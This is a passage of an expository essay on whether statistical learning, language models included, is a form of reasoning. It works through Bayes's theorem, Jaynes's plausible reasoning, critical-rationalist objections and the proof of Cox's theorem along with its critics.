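# Is Statistical Learning a Form of Reasoning? Probability as Logic and the Problem of Induction

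## Deduction, induction and learning from data

Probability as extended logic is the view that a probability measures how plausible a proposition is, given stated information, and that the rules of probability are therefore rules of reasoning. Deductive logic is then the special case in which nothing is uncertain. E. T. Jaynes (2003) defended this view in *Probability Theory* and claimed that the rules of probability are the only consistent rules for drawing conclusions of any kind.

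Many computer programs now learn from data using methods from probability theory and statistics. If Jaynes was right that probability theory gives the correct rules of reasoning, a program that follows those rules would appear to reason. Whether it does depends on several separate claims. Philosophers have argued over one of them since David Hume raised it in 1739. Others concern how neural networks work and are much more recent.

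### Two kinds of inference

An inference is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Robert Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, gives the standard example: Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal. No later discovery about Socrates can undermine the inference, because a discovery that overturned the conclusion would also have to overturn one of the premises. However, deduction cannot take us beyond what the premises already contain.

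Inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true. Henderson illustrates this in *The Problem of Induction* with Hume's example of inferring that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing because earlier loaves that looked like it always were. The next loaf could still be poisonous without contradiction, however many earlier loaves were nourishing.

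New information can also undo an inductive conclusion even though every premise remains true, which never happens in deduction. Peharz borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It seems unlikely that Tim can fly until we learn that Tim is a bird. If we then learn that Tim is sick, flight seems less likely again, although it is still true that Tim is a bird.

The line between deductive and inductive arguments is less clear than textbooks suggest. Shanahan (2022), in *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, reviews a range of proposals for drawing it and finds problems with each. But the Socrates argument is clearly deductive and the bread argument is clearly inductive, and the dispute over machines is about cases like the bread argument.

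### Conditional probability and Bayes's theorem

To treat the bread with numbers one needs a way of writing "how probable is this, given that?" The conditional probability of a proposition *h* given a proposition *e* is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability that *e* is true:

$$p(h \mid e) = \frac{p(h \text{ and } e)}{p(e)}$$

A fair die shows a two with probability 1/6. Suppose someone looks at the die and truthfully reports that the number is even. An even number has probability 1/2, and "two and even" has the same probability as "two", so the probability of a two given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3.

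The definition also works with *h* and *e* exchanged, which gives two expressions for the probability of both together: *p*(*h* | *e*) × *p*(*e*) and *p*(*e* | *h*) × *p*(*h*). Setting them equal and dividing by *p*(*e*) yields Bayes's theorem:

$$p(h \mid e) = \frac{p(e \mid h)\, p(h)}{p(e)}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *e* is evidence. The prior, *p*(*h*), is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. The likelihood, *p*(*e* | *h*), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, *p*(*h* | *e*), is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Updating means replacing the prior with the posterior.

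The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* works through an example in which three engines in a factory make the same product at different speeds and with different fault rates. An inspector picks one item from the day's output, finds it faulty, and wants to know which engine made it.

| Engine | Items a day | Prior | Likelihood of a fault | Faulty items a day | Posterior |
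|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1/6 | 0.04 | 40 | 0.20 |
| B | 2,000 | 1/3 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.20 |
| C | 3,000 | 1/2 | 0.04 | 120 | 0.60 |

The column of faulty items shows why the theorem gives these answers. The factory produces 200 faulty items a day, and 120 of them come from engine C, so the posterior for C is 120/200. Finding the fault raises the probability of engine A from about 0.17 to 0.20. This is inductive support, an increase in the probability of a hypothesis due to evidence that does not entail it, even though the item probably did not come from A. The probability of engine B falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If a second item from the same unidentified engine is also faulty, the posteriors become the new priors, and the same calculation gives about 0.22 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.67 for C.

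This calculation is a deduction, because anyone who accepts the priors and the fault rates has to accept the posteriors. The induction came earlier, when someone counted faults in past output and assumed that the engines would go on producing them at the same rate. Bayes's theorem is applied here with that assumption taken as given, and Hume's problem is how to justify it.

### From Laplace to Jaynes

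Hardly anyone disputes the theorem as mathematics, but people have disputed what the numbers stand for. Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795, wrote that the most important questions of life are for the most part only problems of probability. He took a probability to depend partly on what we know and partly on what we do not. Critics attacked his approach from the middle of the nineteenth century. According to *Honesty in Inference* (2004), a review of Jaynes's book in American Scientist, they included John Venn and later the statistician R. A. Fisher, and their frequentist view, on which a probability is the frequency of an event in a very long run of trials, dominated the twentieth century. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes instead treated probability as partial entailment, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a logical relation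 that fixes how strongly evidence entitles anyone to believe a conclusion. Keynes thought people could see such relations directly. Frank Ramsey replied that he could not, and wanted an argument. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, applied the logical view to scientific inference in a 1939 book that first drew Jaynes to the subject. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox provided something like the argument Ramsey had asked for, deriving the rules of probability from requirements of consistency on degrees of plausibility. In 1954 the mathematician George Pólya described, without numbers, the patterns of guessing by which mathematicians find their theorems before they prove them. Jaynes began lecturing on Pólya's work at Stanford in 1956, joined it to Cox's theorem, and spent some forty years on the result.

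### How machines learn from data

Statistical learning means fitting a model to data so that it predicts cases outside those data. For a spam filter, the data are several thousand emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns the words of an email into a probability that the email is spam. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. A common measure is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, each of which should reduce the total loss. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the parameters with the lowest total loss are the ones that make the observed labels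 most probable. As Peharz points out, this kind of training is therefore a search for the maximum likelihood. A low loss on the training emails is weak evidence that the model will work on new ones, since a model with enough parameters can store all the training emails and still fail on the next one. Developers therefore hold some emails back during training and measure the loss on those.

Ordinary training only partly resembles Bayesian updating. In a fully Bayesian treatment, the parameters are uncertain quantities, and learning consists of updating their prior distribution to a posterior using the data. Ordinary training settles on a single set of parameters and discards the rest, including sets that fit the data almost as well. The held-out test measures only how the filter does on emails already collected, and if spammers change their habits next month, the score may be no guide to how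 the filter will perform. Relying on the score therefore again requires a step from observed to unobserved cases.

A language model is a neural network trained on text. The network is a formula with up to trillions of parameters. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. Because that token is already in the text, developers can train on trillions of tokens without anyone labelling them. In later stages, developers usually train the network on sample instructions with good responses, on people's judgements of which of two responses is better, and on problems in mathematics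 or programming where a computer can check the answer. When they use judgements or checked answers, they train the network to produce responses that score highly rather than to predict text.

When a language model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after the words "The capital of France is", that is the probability that "Paris" comes next in the sentence. Jaynes's probabilities attach to propositions, such as the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. The two probabilities may often be close, but they can differ, for instance when a popular error is more common in print than the truth.

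### The argument

With these pieces in place one can set out a case for the claim that learning machines reason.

1. Drawing conclusions that evidence supports without entailing is reasoning.
2. The rules of probability are the correct rules for it.
3. Statistical learning systems follow those rules closely enough.
4. Whatever follows the correct rules closely enough reasons.

It follows that statistical learning systems, language models among them, reason.

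This argument is a reconstruction that Jaynes never stated in this form. He argued for the first two premises. He also held that a programmer could build a machine that "does plausible reasoning instead of deductive reasoning", which is close to premise 4. But he had in mind a machine whose designers choose its rules of inference beforehand, whereas a language model acquires whatever rules it has in training, and he died two decades before such models came into wide use. He was scathing about the software of his own day, writing that very few programs met his requirements and that most used intuitive procedures that nobody had derived from any principle. He might well have wanted evidence for premise 3 before accepting it.

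Premises 2, 3 and 4 lead to the conclusion, and premise 1 justifies using the word "reasons" in it. How much the conclusion claims depends on how strictly reasoning is defined. Peharz counts processing stored information into new insights as reasoning, and grants that a pocket calculator does this on a small scale. If reasoning is no more than that, the conclusion is true but not very interesting. Premise 4 is also weak in its use of "follows", because a system's answers might agree with the rules of probability even if the system doesn't use those rules to produce them.

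All four premises have opponents. Premise 1 conflicts with Hume, who, on Henderson's account, traced inductive inferences to custom and not to reason. It also conflicts with Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting laws and never by confirming them, as Costa (2025) recounts in *From Hume to Jaynes*. Frequentist statisticians reject premise 2 because they reserve probability for long-run frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes other critics, who would represent complete ignorance with a range of probabilities, or with none, where Jaynes would assign a single number. Peharz wants probability to be the core language of artificial intelligence, but denies premise 3 for standard neural networks because a network trained to predict a label from a set of features has trouble predicting some of the features from the others.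 One can object to premise 4 with a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. Block imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and that in his view has no intelligence at all.

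## Plausible reasoning as Jaynes defines it

Jaynes opens his book with a policeman on a dark and apparently empty street. A burglar alarm goes off, and the policeman sees a broken window in a jewellery shop across the road. A masked man climbs out through the window with a bag that turns out to be full of expensive jewellery. The policeman decides at once that the man is dishonest.

The policeman cannot have deduced this. The man might own the shop, and might have been walking home from a masquerade party without his key when a passing lorry threw a stone through the window, so he went in to protect his stock. Hardly anyone would believe that story, but it fits everything the policeman saw. Jaynes grants that the policeman's reasoning has "a certain degree of validity" and sets out to find its rules. He and Pólya use the term "plausible reasoning" for drawing conclusions that the evidence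 makes more or less credible but does not prove.

### Strong and weak syllogisms

Jaynes reduces deductive reasoning to two patterns, which he traces to Aristotle and calls strong syllogisms. Both start from the premise "if A is true, then B is true". If we then learn that A is true, we can conclude that B is true, and if we learn instead that B is false, we can conclude that A is false. In his example, A is "it will start to rain by 10 a.m." and B is "the sky will become cloudy before 10 a.m." If it starts to rain by ten, the sky must have become cloudy before ten, and if the sky stays clear until ten, it can't have started to rain by then.

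At a quarter to ten, however, we may know only that the sky is cloudy. Deducing rain from this would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because clouds often come without rain. The clouds are still a good reason to take an umbrella. Jaynes calls this inference a weak syllogism: B is true, therefore A becomes more plausible. Another weak syllogism applies when A is false. If we learn that it will not rain by ten, clouds become less plausible, because we have lost one reason to expect them.

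The policeman's inference is weaker than either, since a burglar does not have to leave by a broken window with a bag of jewellery. Its premise is only that B becomes more plausible if A is true.

| Type | Premise | We learn that | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | If A, then B | A is true | B is true |
| Strong | If A, then B | B is false | A is false |
| Weak | If A, then B | B is true | A becomes more plausible |
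| Weak | If A, then B | A is false | B becomes less plausible |
| Weak (the policeman) | If A, then B becomes more plausible | B is true | A becomes more plausible |

Jaynes thought the word "weak" was misleading because weak syllogisms cover cases that deduction cannot settle. Given "if A, then B", we cannot deduce whether A is true from the truth of B, or whether B is true from the falsity of A. He therefore regarded plausible reasoning as an extension of logic.

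Strong syllogisms can be chained to any length and the last conclusion will be as certain as the premises, but weak syllogisms cannot be chained this way. For example, learning that a playing card is a club makes it certain that the card is black, and learning that a card is black raises the probability that it is a spade from 1/4 to 1/2, but a club is never a spade. Reasoning from club to black to spade fails because the second step ignores the information that the card is a club.

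Jaynes took the weak syllogisms from Pólya. In *Preliminary remarks on a logic of plausible inference* (1949), Pólya had formulated a simple pattern of this kind and argued from examples that it applies to pure mathematics as well as to experimental science. When a mathematician checks some consequences of a conjecture, each one that holds makes the conjecture more credible. Pólya thought that these patterns resembled the rules of probability only qualitatively, but Jaynes found his examples so thorough that he suspected the resemblance was more than qualitative.

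### The syllogisms as probabilities

There is more to it, as Bayes's theorem shows. If A implies B, the likelihood *p*(B | A) is 1, and the theorem reduces to

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}$$

Since *p*(B) cannot be more than 1, learning B never lowers the probability of A, and raises it whenever *p*(B) is below 1 and A was possible to begin with. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3 and the probability of clouds is 0.5. Once we see clouds, the probability of rain is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Out of 100 such mornings, 50 would be cloudy, including all 30 rainy ones.

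The same theorem gives the other weak syllogism. Given clouds, the probability of no rain is 0.4, so

$$p(B \mid \text{not } A) = \frac{p(\text{not } A \mid B)\,p(B)}{p(\text{not } A)} = \frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.29$$

Learning that it will not rain lowers the probability of clouds from 0.5 to about 0.29, because 20 of the 70 dry mornings are cloudy.

The same 100 mornings also give the strong syllogisms. All 30 rainy mornings are cloudy, so the probability of clouds given rain is 1. None of the 50 clear mornings is rainy, so the probability of rain given a clear sky is 0. This is what Jaynes means when he calls deductive logic a limiting case of probability theory. Further evidence that is consistent with what we already hold certain cannot change a probability of 0 or 1, just as no later discovery can undermine a sound deduction.

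Working with numbers also exposes a small flaw in the verbal version. Pólya called "A implies B; B is true; therefore A is more credible" the fundamental inductive pattern. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau test it on a railway timetable in *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles. Trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes on Mondays, but also on every other day. Seeing them run every 15 minutes today therefore doesn't make it more credible that today is Monday, although the pattern implies that it should. Here *p*(B) is 1, and dividing by 1 leaves the probability of Monday at 1/7. Jaynes's inequality allows for this case because it requires only that A become at least as probable as before, but his wording of the syllogism does not.

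Wagenmakers and Gronau wonder whether, in mathematics, confirming a consequence of a conjecture might always make the conjecture more plausible, because the consequence was never certain beforehand in the few conjectures they tried. It does not always do so if "implies" has its formal meaning, in which "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Every conjecture then implies that 2 + 2 = 4, which is already certain, so checking that sum should not make anyone more confident of the conjecture.

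### Why the policeman is so sure

The policeman's syllogism has the weakest premise of the five, yet its conclusion is nearly as firm as a deduction. Jaynes explains this with the general form of the theorem, in which learning B multiplies the probability of A by *p*(B | A)/*p*(B). Because the numerator is at most 1, evidence can greatly raise the probability of a hypothesis only if the evidence was very improbable beforehand, as a masked man climbing out of a jewellery shop was. But improbable evidence does not always support a hypothesis. The alarm was also unlikely to go off at that exact second, yet the timing did not make burglary more probable, because a burglar was no more likely than a stone to set it off then.

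The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that a proposition is true divided by the probability that it is false. If we write Bayes's theorem once for A and once for not-A and divide one by the other, *p*(B) drops out:

$$\frac{p(A \mid B)}{p(\text{not } A \mid B)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{p(B \mid A)}{p(B \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if A is false.

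Jaynes gives no figures for the policeman example, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose that for each burglar out at night there are 1,000 honest men, so the prior odds that the man is a burglar are 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that a burglar produces a scene like this one on one night in 100, and an honest man on one night in 10 million. The likelihood ratio is then 100,000, and the posterior odds are 100 to 1, a probability of about 0.99.

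Jaynes then asks us to imagine that every policeman saw such scenes several times a night, and that the man always turned out to be innocent. Policemen would soon learn to ignore them. If we change the calculation so that honest men produce such scenes on one night in 10,000, a thousand times more often than before, the likelihood ratio falls to 100 and the posterior odds of guilt fall to 1 to 10. The man is now probably innocent, even though the scene and the behavior of burglars are unchanged.

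Past experience enters the inference through the likelihoods and the prior odds, neither of which appears in Jaynes's first wording of the syllogism. Stevenson (2001), in a mailing-list query titled *Questions about Polya's "Plausible Reasoning"*, reports that Pólya described deductive syllogisms as impersonal, universal, self-sufficient and definitive. The policeman's inference is not self-sufficient, because it depends on a lifetime of information that is missing from the premises. Two policemen with different careers could reasonably disagree about the same masked man. Jaynes would still call the inference impersonal, because two people with the same information would have to agree.

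As with the factory inspector's fault rates, the arithmetic does not justify inferring the probability of such a scene tonight from the scenes policemen have witnessed.

### Logical and causal connection

Jaynes insists that the premises of his syllogisms state logical connections rather than causal ones. Rain at ten o'clock logically implies that there were clouds at a quarter to ten, even though the rain did not cause them. The causal connection runs from clouds to rain and is uncertain. Jaynes takes an argument from Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher, who pointed out in 1966 that "if A, then B" entails "if not B, then not A", whereas causal relations do not reverse this way. A fire causes smoke, but the absence of smoke does not cause the absence of a fire.

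Jaynes, in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), shows how far apart the two kinds of connection can be. Suppose that a detector registers particles at a known average rate of ten a minute, and that the number in one stretch of time has no influence on the number in another. We expect five in the first half-minute, and that count, once we have it, does not help us predict the second half. Now suppose that someone tells us the whole minute produced 20. Our best estimate for the first half becomes ten. In general, if there were *n*₂ counts in a period of length *t*₂, the probability that *n*₁ of them fell in its first part, of length *t*₁, is

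$$p(n_1 \mid n_2) = \binom{n_2}{n_1}\left(\frac{t_1}{t_2}\right)^{n_1}\left(1-\frac{t_1}{t_2}\right)^{n_2-n_1}$$

The average rate does not appear in this formula, although it is usually considered the only physical cause of the counts. The total for the minute is highly relevant to the count in the first half, even though it includes later counts that could not have affected that half.

Jaynes uses this argument against people who treat probabilities as physical influences. He calls their error the mind projection fallacy because it mistakes features of our knowledge for features of nature. The argument is good against that view but weaker against frequentists, who can point out that among all minutes with 20 counts, the first half contains ten on average.

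### The robot and its desiderata

Jaynes derives the rules of plausible reasoning by imagining a robot whose designers choose how it reasons. He sets three conditions for its reasoning and calls them desiderata rather than axioms because they are goals, not claims that something is true.

1. Real numbers represent degrees of plausibility.
2. The robot's reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense.
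3. The robot reasons consistently.

Jaynes uses numbers for an engineering reason. The robot's brain is a physical device and has to store each plausibility as something definite, such as a voltage or a binary code. By convention a greater number means greater plausibility, and he also assumes that an infinitesimal increase in plausibility makes only an infinitesimal increase in the number. He does not claim that people have such numbers in their heads. The robot has only one number for each proposition, but he notes that a full description of a human state of mind would also need numbers for how important, amusing or morally right we find the proposition.

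Agreement with common sense fixes the direction in which the robot's plausibilities change, but not the size of the changes. Suppose new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged. Then "A and B" must not become less plausible, and "not A" must become less plausible.

Consistency has three parts. If the robot can reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way must give the same result. It must take into account all the relevant evidence it has, which rules out the slide from club to spade. And it must assign the same plausibilities whenever its state of knowledge is the same. If all it knows is that someone will draw one of ten numbered balls, it has no grounds for treating ball 4 differently from ball 7, since swapping their labels would not change its state of knowledge.

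Jaynes adds no further conditions, and he writes that this surprises most students. He claims that these conditions allow only one set of rules, the rules of probability, and proves it using Cox's theorem.

The robot is also restricted to propositions that have an unambiguous meaning and are definitely true or definitely false. Jaynes illustrates this with two of his own beliefs: that Beethoven and Berlioz never met, and that Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than Berlioz's. The robot may assess the first belief but not, for the time being, the second. The first is allowed even though nobody is likely ever to settle it. The composers' lives overlapped by 24 years, but Jaynes doubts that they met because Berlioz's memoirs mention no meeting. This is itself plausible reasoning, since a meeting would have made a mention more likely. The restriction excludes a great deal, because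 much ordinary writing, including the writing from which language models learn, consists of claims like the one about the music.

### Norms, psychology and thinking machines

Jaynes says his subject is the norms of reasoning, not psychology. Human brains have inconsistencies that he does not want to reproduce, so experiments in which people misjudge probabilities would not count against his theory. He tests the desiderata by asking whether a rational person who found that they were violating one would wish to change their thinking. Readers who dislike the robot's reasoning may design another robot. If they come to trust Jaynes's robot with their own problems, he counts that as an achievement of the theory, not an assumption.

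Psychology still plays a part in Jaynes's account. In the earlier *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?*, he took it as a fact that human brains reach plausible conclusions in a fairly regular way, and the book still requires agreement with human common sense. But a theory of norms cannot tell us whether a particular brain or network conforms to them. To find that out, we have to examine the brain or network itself.

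To answer whether a machine could reason, Jaynes repeats a reply he heard the mathematician John von Neumann give at Princeton in 1948. When someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think, von Neumann asked to be told precisely what a machine could not do, and promised that "then I can always make a machine which will do just that". Jaynes concludes that the only real limit on building thinking machines is our ignorance of what thinking consists of. He answers possible objections based on Gödel's theorem or undecidable problems by pointing out that the human brain exists and does think.

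This is a good reply to someone who names a task, but not to someone who accepts that a machine could perform every task and still denies that it thinks. The appeal to the brain will convince only people who already regard the brain as a kind of machine. Von Neumann's condition also turned out to be stricter than necessary. Jaynes expected that no robot would recognise the finer shades of meaning in ordinary language until somebody reduced that skill to a prescribed set of operations. Language models now recognise many of these shades of meaning, although nobody prescribed the operations.

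### Is the policeman's inference valid at all?

In his second paragraph of discussion, Jaynes assumes that the policeman's inference has some validity, and he builds on this without ever arguing for it. Critical rationalists, following Popper, do not accept the assumption. They hold that knowledge grows when people guess and then criticise their guesses, and that evidence never gives a guess positive support.

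In *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, a writer calling himself Curi agrees that the policeman's conclusion is not a deduction. But he objects that Jaynes then appeals to his readers' intuitions, asserts that everyone reasons this way, and ignores Popper's arguments that doing so is a mistake. The later mathematics is rigorous only if one accepts Jaynes's initial assumptions, so it cannot persuade anyone who rejects them. Curi also asks how evidence that supports an idea differs from evidence that is merely consistent with it.

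Probability gives a clear answer to that last question. Evidence is consistent with a hypothesis if both can be true, and supports it if it raises the hypothesis's probability. The masked man's behaviour is consistent with both innocence and guilt, but supports only guilt. This answer helps only someone who already accepts that hypotheses have probabilities.

One commenter told Curi that the complaint misses the point because Jaynes doesn't present the inference as a deduction. The only argument for it is the informal observation that people use it all the time and it seems to work. The commenter added that Popper himself wrote that science, philosophy and rational thought "must all start from common sense", as Jaynes does. Others asked Curi which of the three desiderata he rejected, and pointed out that critical rationalism has unproved axioms too. Curi answered that unproved axioms are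 a problem only for people who demand that ideas be justified, which critical rationalists no longer do.

I think Curi is right about the structure of the argument. Jaynes shows what follows if one wants numerical degrees of plausibility that respect common sense and consistency. A reader who doesn't want them can accept the whole proof without believing that the policeman has any evidence of guilt. The commenter's defence is also circular as an answer to a sceptic, because it relies on past success to infer that plausible reasoning will keep working. But it isn't a fault to start from common sense. Every argument needs some starting assumption, and few people could honestly say that what the policeman saw gave him no reason to stop the man.

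Critical rationalists have their own account of what the policeman should do. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, an essay by a researcher who works on Bayesian methods in machine learning, describes a cycle of thinking of several options, criticising each as hard as possible, and acting on whichever survives. The policeman would compare the burglary with the story of the party and the lorry, and reject the story because it needs too many coincidences. A Bayesian will reply that "too many coincidences" is itself a judgement of probability. The essay accepts calculations of probability as one form of criticism, but objects to numbers that no data constrain. The figures used above for the policeman are open to that objection because they are not based on any count. The odds of 100 to 1 are therefore only as reliable as the guesses behind them. But the scene would still raise the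 probability that the man is a burglar under any figures on which burglars produce such scenes more often than honest men do.

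## Cox's theorem: why degrees of plausibility should be probabilities

According to Cox's theorem, the rules of probability are in effect the only rules that meet Jaynes's desiderata, even though the desiderata do not mention probability. The theorem is the main support for premise 2, the claim that the rules of probability are the correct rules for plausible reasoning.

### What the theorem assumes

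Let (A | X) stand for the plausibility of A given the information X, and (A | B, X) for its plausibility once we add B to that information. These plausibilities can be numbers on any scale, not necessarily probabilities, as long as a greater number means greater plausibility. Cox never collected his assumptions in one place. *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003), a guide to the theorem and its critics, gives a version that can be summarized in five assumptions.

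1. Each plausibility (A | X) is a single real number.
2. Logically equivalent propositions are equally plausible, and a tautology such as "it will rain or it will not" has the highest plausibility there is.
3. The plausibility of "not A" is a function *S* of the plausibility of A: (not A | X) = *S*[(A | X)]. When A becomes more plausible, "not A" does not.
4. The plausibility of "A and B" is a function *F* of two others: (A and B | X) = *F*[(A | B, X), (B | X)]. *F* is continuous, and it rises whenever either of the two rises, unless the other stands for certain falsehood.
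5. The possible plausibilities leave no gaps. Pick any three values, and some state of information gives values as close to them as we like to A, to B given A, and to C given both.

The fourth assumption lets us judge whether a morning will be both cloudy and rainy by asking how plausible clouds are, and then how plausible rain is if there are clouds. The separate plausibilities of A and B would not be enough. When someone tosses a fair coin, heads and tails are equally plausible, but "heads and tails" is impossible, while "heads and heads" is just heads. A function of only the two separate plausibilities would therefore have to give two different answers for the same inputs. The plausibility of "A and B" might depend on four numbers, the plausibility of each proposition alone and of each given the other. Van Horn counts nine distinct ways of selecting from these and rules out five. He admits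 that he has no compelling reason to choose among the other four and takes the simplest.

### The proof

"A and B and C" is the same proposition whether we first join A to B or first join B to C, so its plausibility must come out the same both ways. Let *z* be the plausibility of C, *y* that of B given C, and *x* that of A given B and C. Joining B and C first gives *F*(*y*, *z*) for that pair and *F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*)) for all three. Joining A and B first gives *F*(*x*, *y*) for that pair given C, and then *F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*) for all three. Therefore

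$$F(F(x,y),z) = F(x,F(y,z))$$

This property is called associativity, and it excludes many functions. Suppose the robot averaged its two inputs, and *x*, *y* and *z* were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 0.55, but starting with the last two gives 0.4. Multiplication gives 0.064 either way.

Addition is associative too, and the mathematician János Aczél proved that every continuous, strictly increasing, associative function is addition on a suitable scale. In symbols, there is an increasing function *g* for which *g*(*F*(*x*, *y*)) = *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*). Exponentials turn sums into products, so if we relabel each plausibility *x* as *w*(*x*) = *e*^*g*(*x*), we get the product rule:

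$$w(A \text{ and } B \mid X) = w(A \mid B, X) \times w(B \mid X)$$

The new scale runs from 0 to 1. Joining a tautology to A does not change A's plausibility, so certain truth must have the value 1, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Certain falsehood must have the value 0, because if the lowest value were some positive number, multiplying two values slightly above it would give one lower still. The product rule also yields Bayes's theorem, by the same exchange of A and B as before. The robot has to use all its evidence, so when it learns B it must update from (A | X) to (A | B, X).

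The rule for "not" takes a little more work. Negating a proposition twice restores it, so *S*(*S*(*x*)) = *x*. A second condition comes from working out "B and not A" in two ways. Let *y* now be the value of B on the new scale and *x* the value of "A and B". By the product rule, A given B has the value *x*/*y*, so "B and not A" has the value *y* × *S*(*x*/*y*). Alternatively, we can start from "not both A and B", which has the value *S*(*x*). Whenever B is false, "not both" is true, so the product rule gives *S*(*y*)/*S*(*x*) for "not B" given "not both". B given "not both" then has the value *S*(*S*(*y*)/*S*(*x*)), and multiplying by *S*(*x*) gives "B and not A" again. The two results must agree:

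$$y\,S\!\left(\frac{x}{y}\right) = S(x)\,S\!\left(\frac{S(y)}{S(x)}\right)$$

Ordinary probability, with *S*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, passes this test in the rainy-morning example. The probability of clouds is 0.5 and the probability of clouds with rain is 0.3, so the probability of rain given clouds is 0.6. The first route gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 for a cloudy, dry morning. On the second route, the probability of "not both" is 0.7 and the probability of clouds given "not both" is 2/7, so the product is again 0.2.

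Jaynes found that the general solution is *S*(*x*) = (1 − *x*^*m*)^(1/*m*), where *m* can be any positive number. If we raise every value to the power *m* and call the result *p*, this becomes the sum rule:

$$p(A \mid X) + p(\text{not } A \mid X) = 1$$

Raising values to a power is only another change of scale, and it preserves the product rule. The two rules together also imply additivity, which means that if A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities.

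The theorem allows the robot to store odds instead of probabilities, with infinity for certain truth. Its function for "not" would then be *S*(*x*) = 1/*x*, and its function for "and" would be *F*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*/(1 + *x* + *y*). These formulas differ from the ones for probabilities but give equivalent results. For example, two independent propositions, each at even odds, would get joint odds of 1/3, which is a probability of 1/4. When Jaynes calls the rules of probability unique, he means that any system satisfying the assumptions is probability theory up to a change of scale. The assumptions do not determine the probability of each proposition, so a robot that starts with 0.3 for rain and one that starts with 0.7 both satisfy all five.

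### One number or two

Glenn Shafer, who developed a rival theory of "belief functions", objects to Cox's use of a single real number for plausibility and to both of Cox's functions. He holds that fully describing someone's attitude to A takes two numbers, one for how strongly they believe it and one for how strongly they doubt it. When there is little evidence, both can be low, so neither determines the other and there is no function *S*.

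Shafer asks whether anything lives in orbit around the star Sirius. Most of us have no idea. If we express that ignorance by treating "life" and "no life" as equally probable, life has probability 1/2. But we could also list three possibilities: life, planets without life, and no planets. Treating these as equally probable gives life a probability of 1/3, although we have learned nothing about Sirius. Shafer would instead assign no belief to either answer.

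Van Horn replies that the two lists express different information. Anyone who writes the second list has left out life without planets, and so must know that life needs planets. Life and planets can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations, two of them with life. If these are equally probable, the probability of life is 1/2. Learning that life needs planets rules out one of the two combinations with life, so the probability should fall to 1/3. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that people have to work out exactly what they know before they can put a number on their ignorance. Van Horn also argues on practical grounds that single numbers are the simplest choice and fit the usual method of choosing the action with the greatest expected benefit. That is a good reason for an engineer to use them, but it doesn't make someone who uses two numbers irrational.

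Jaynes thought that the physical nature of the robot's brain practically forced it to represent plausibilities as real numbers. Norton, a philosopher of science who thinks there are no universal rules of induction, points out in his draft chapter *Why Not Bayes* that a computer can store and work with all sorts of structures. Using single numbers also requires that we can compare the plausibility of any two propositions. It is not obvious that reason demands this, for example that we say whether it is more plausible that Beethoven met Berlioz or that there is life near Sirius. Jaynes himself allowed in an appendix that a system in which some plausibilities are not comparable might be a reasonable alternative.

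Norton also asks why the plausibility of "A and B" must be a function of other plausibilities at all. Cox and Jaynes point to deduction, where we can establish "A and B" by establishing B and then A given B. Norton answers that rules of deduction often fail in induction. For example, evidence can strongly support A and strongly support B, yet refute the two together. Cox's function handles this case because one of its inputs is the plausibility of A *given B*. But Norton is right that nobody has shown that such a function must exist.

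The proof also requires *F* to rise whenever either input rises. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who work on another rival called possibility theory, use a rule that violates only this requirement. They let "A and B" be exactly as plausible as the less plausible of the two inputs. This rule is associative and continuous, yet no change of scale turns it into multiplication. If A given B stays at 0.5 while B goes from 0.6 to 0.9, "A and B" stays at 0.5. Most people would expect it to go up, but Jaynes's appeal to common sense required only that it not go down, so the proof depends on a stronger intuition than the one he stated.

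### Propositions that are neither true nor false

The philosopher Mark Colyvan objects to the second assumption because it includes the law of excluded middle, the principle that for any proposition, either it or its negation is true. Some logicians reject this law for parts of mathematics, and others doubt it for vague statements. For example, if Jim is five feet eleven, "Jim is tall" may be neither simply true nor simply false.

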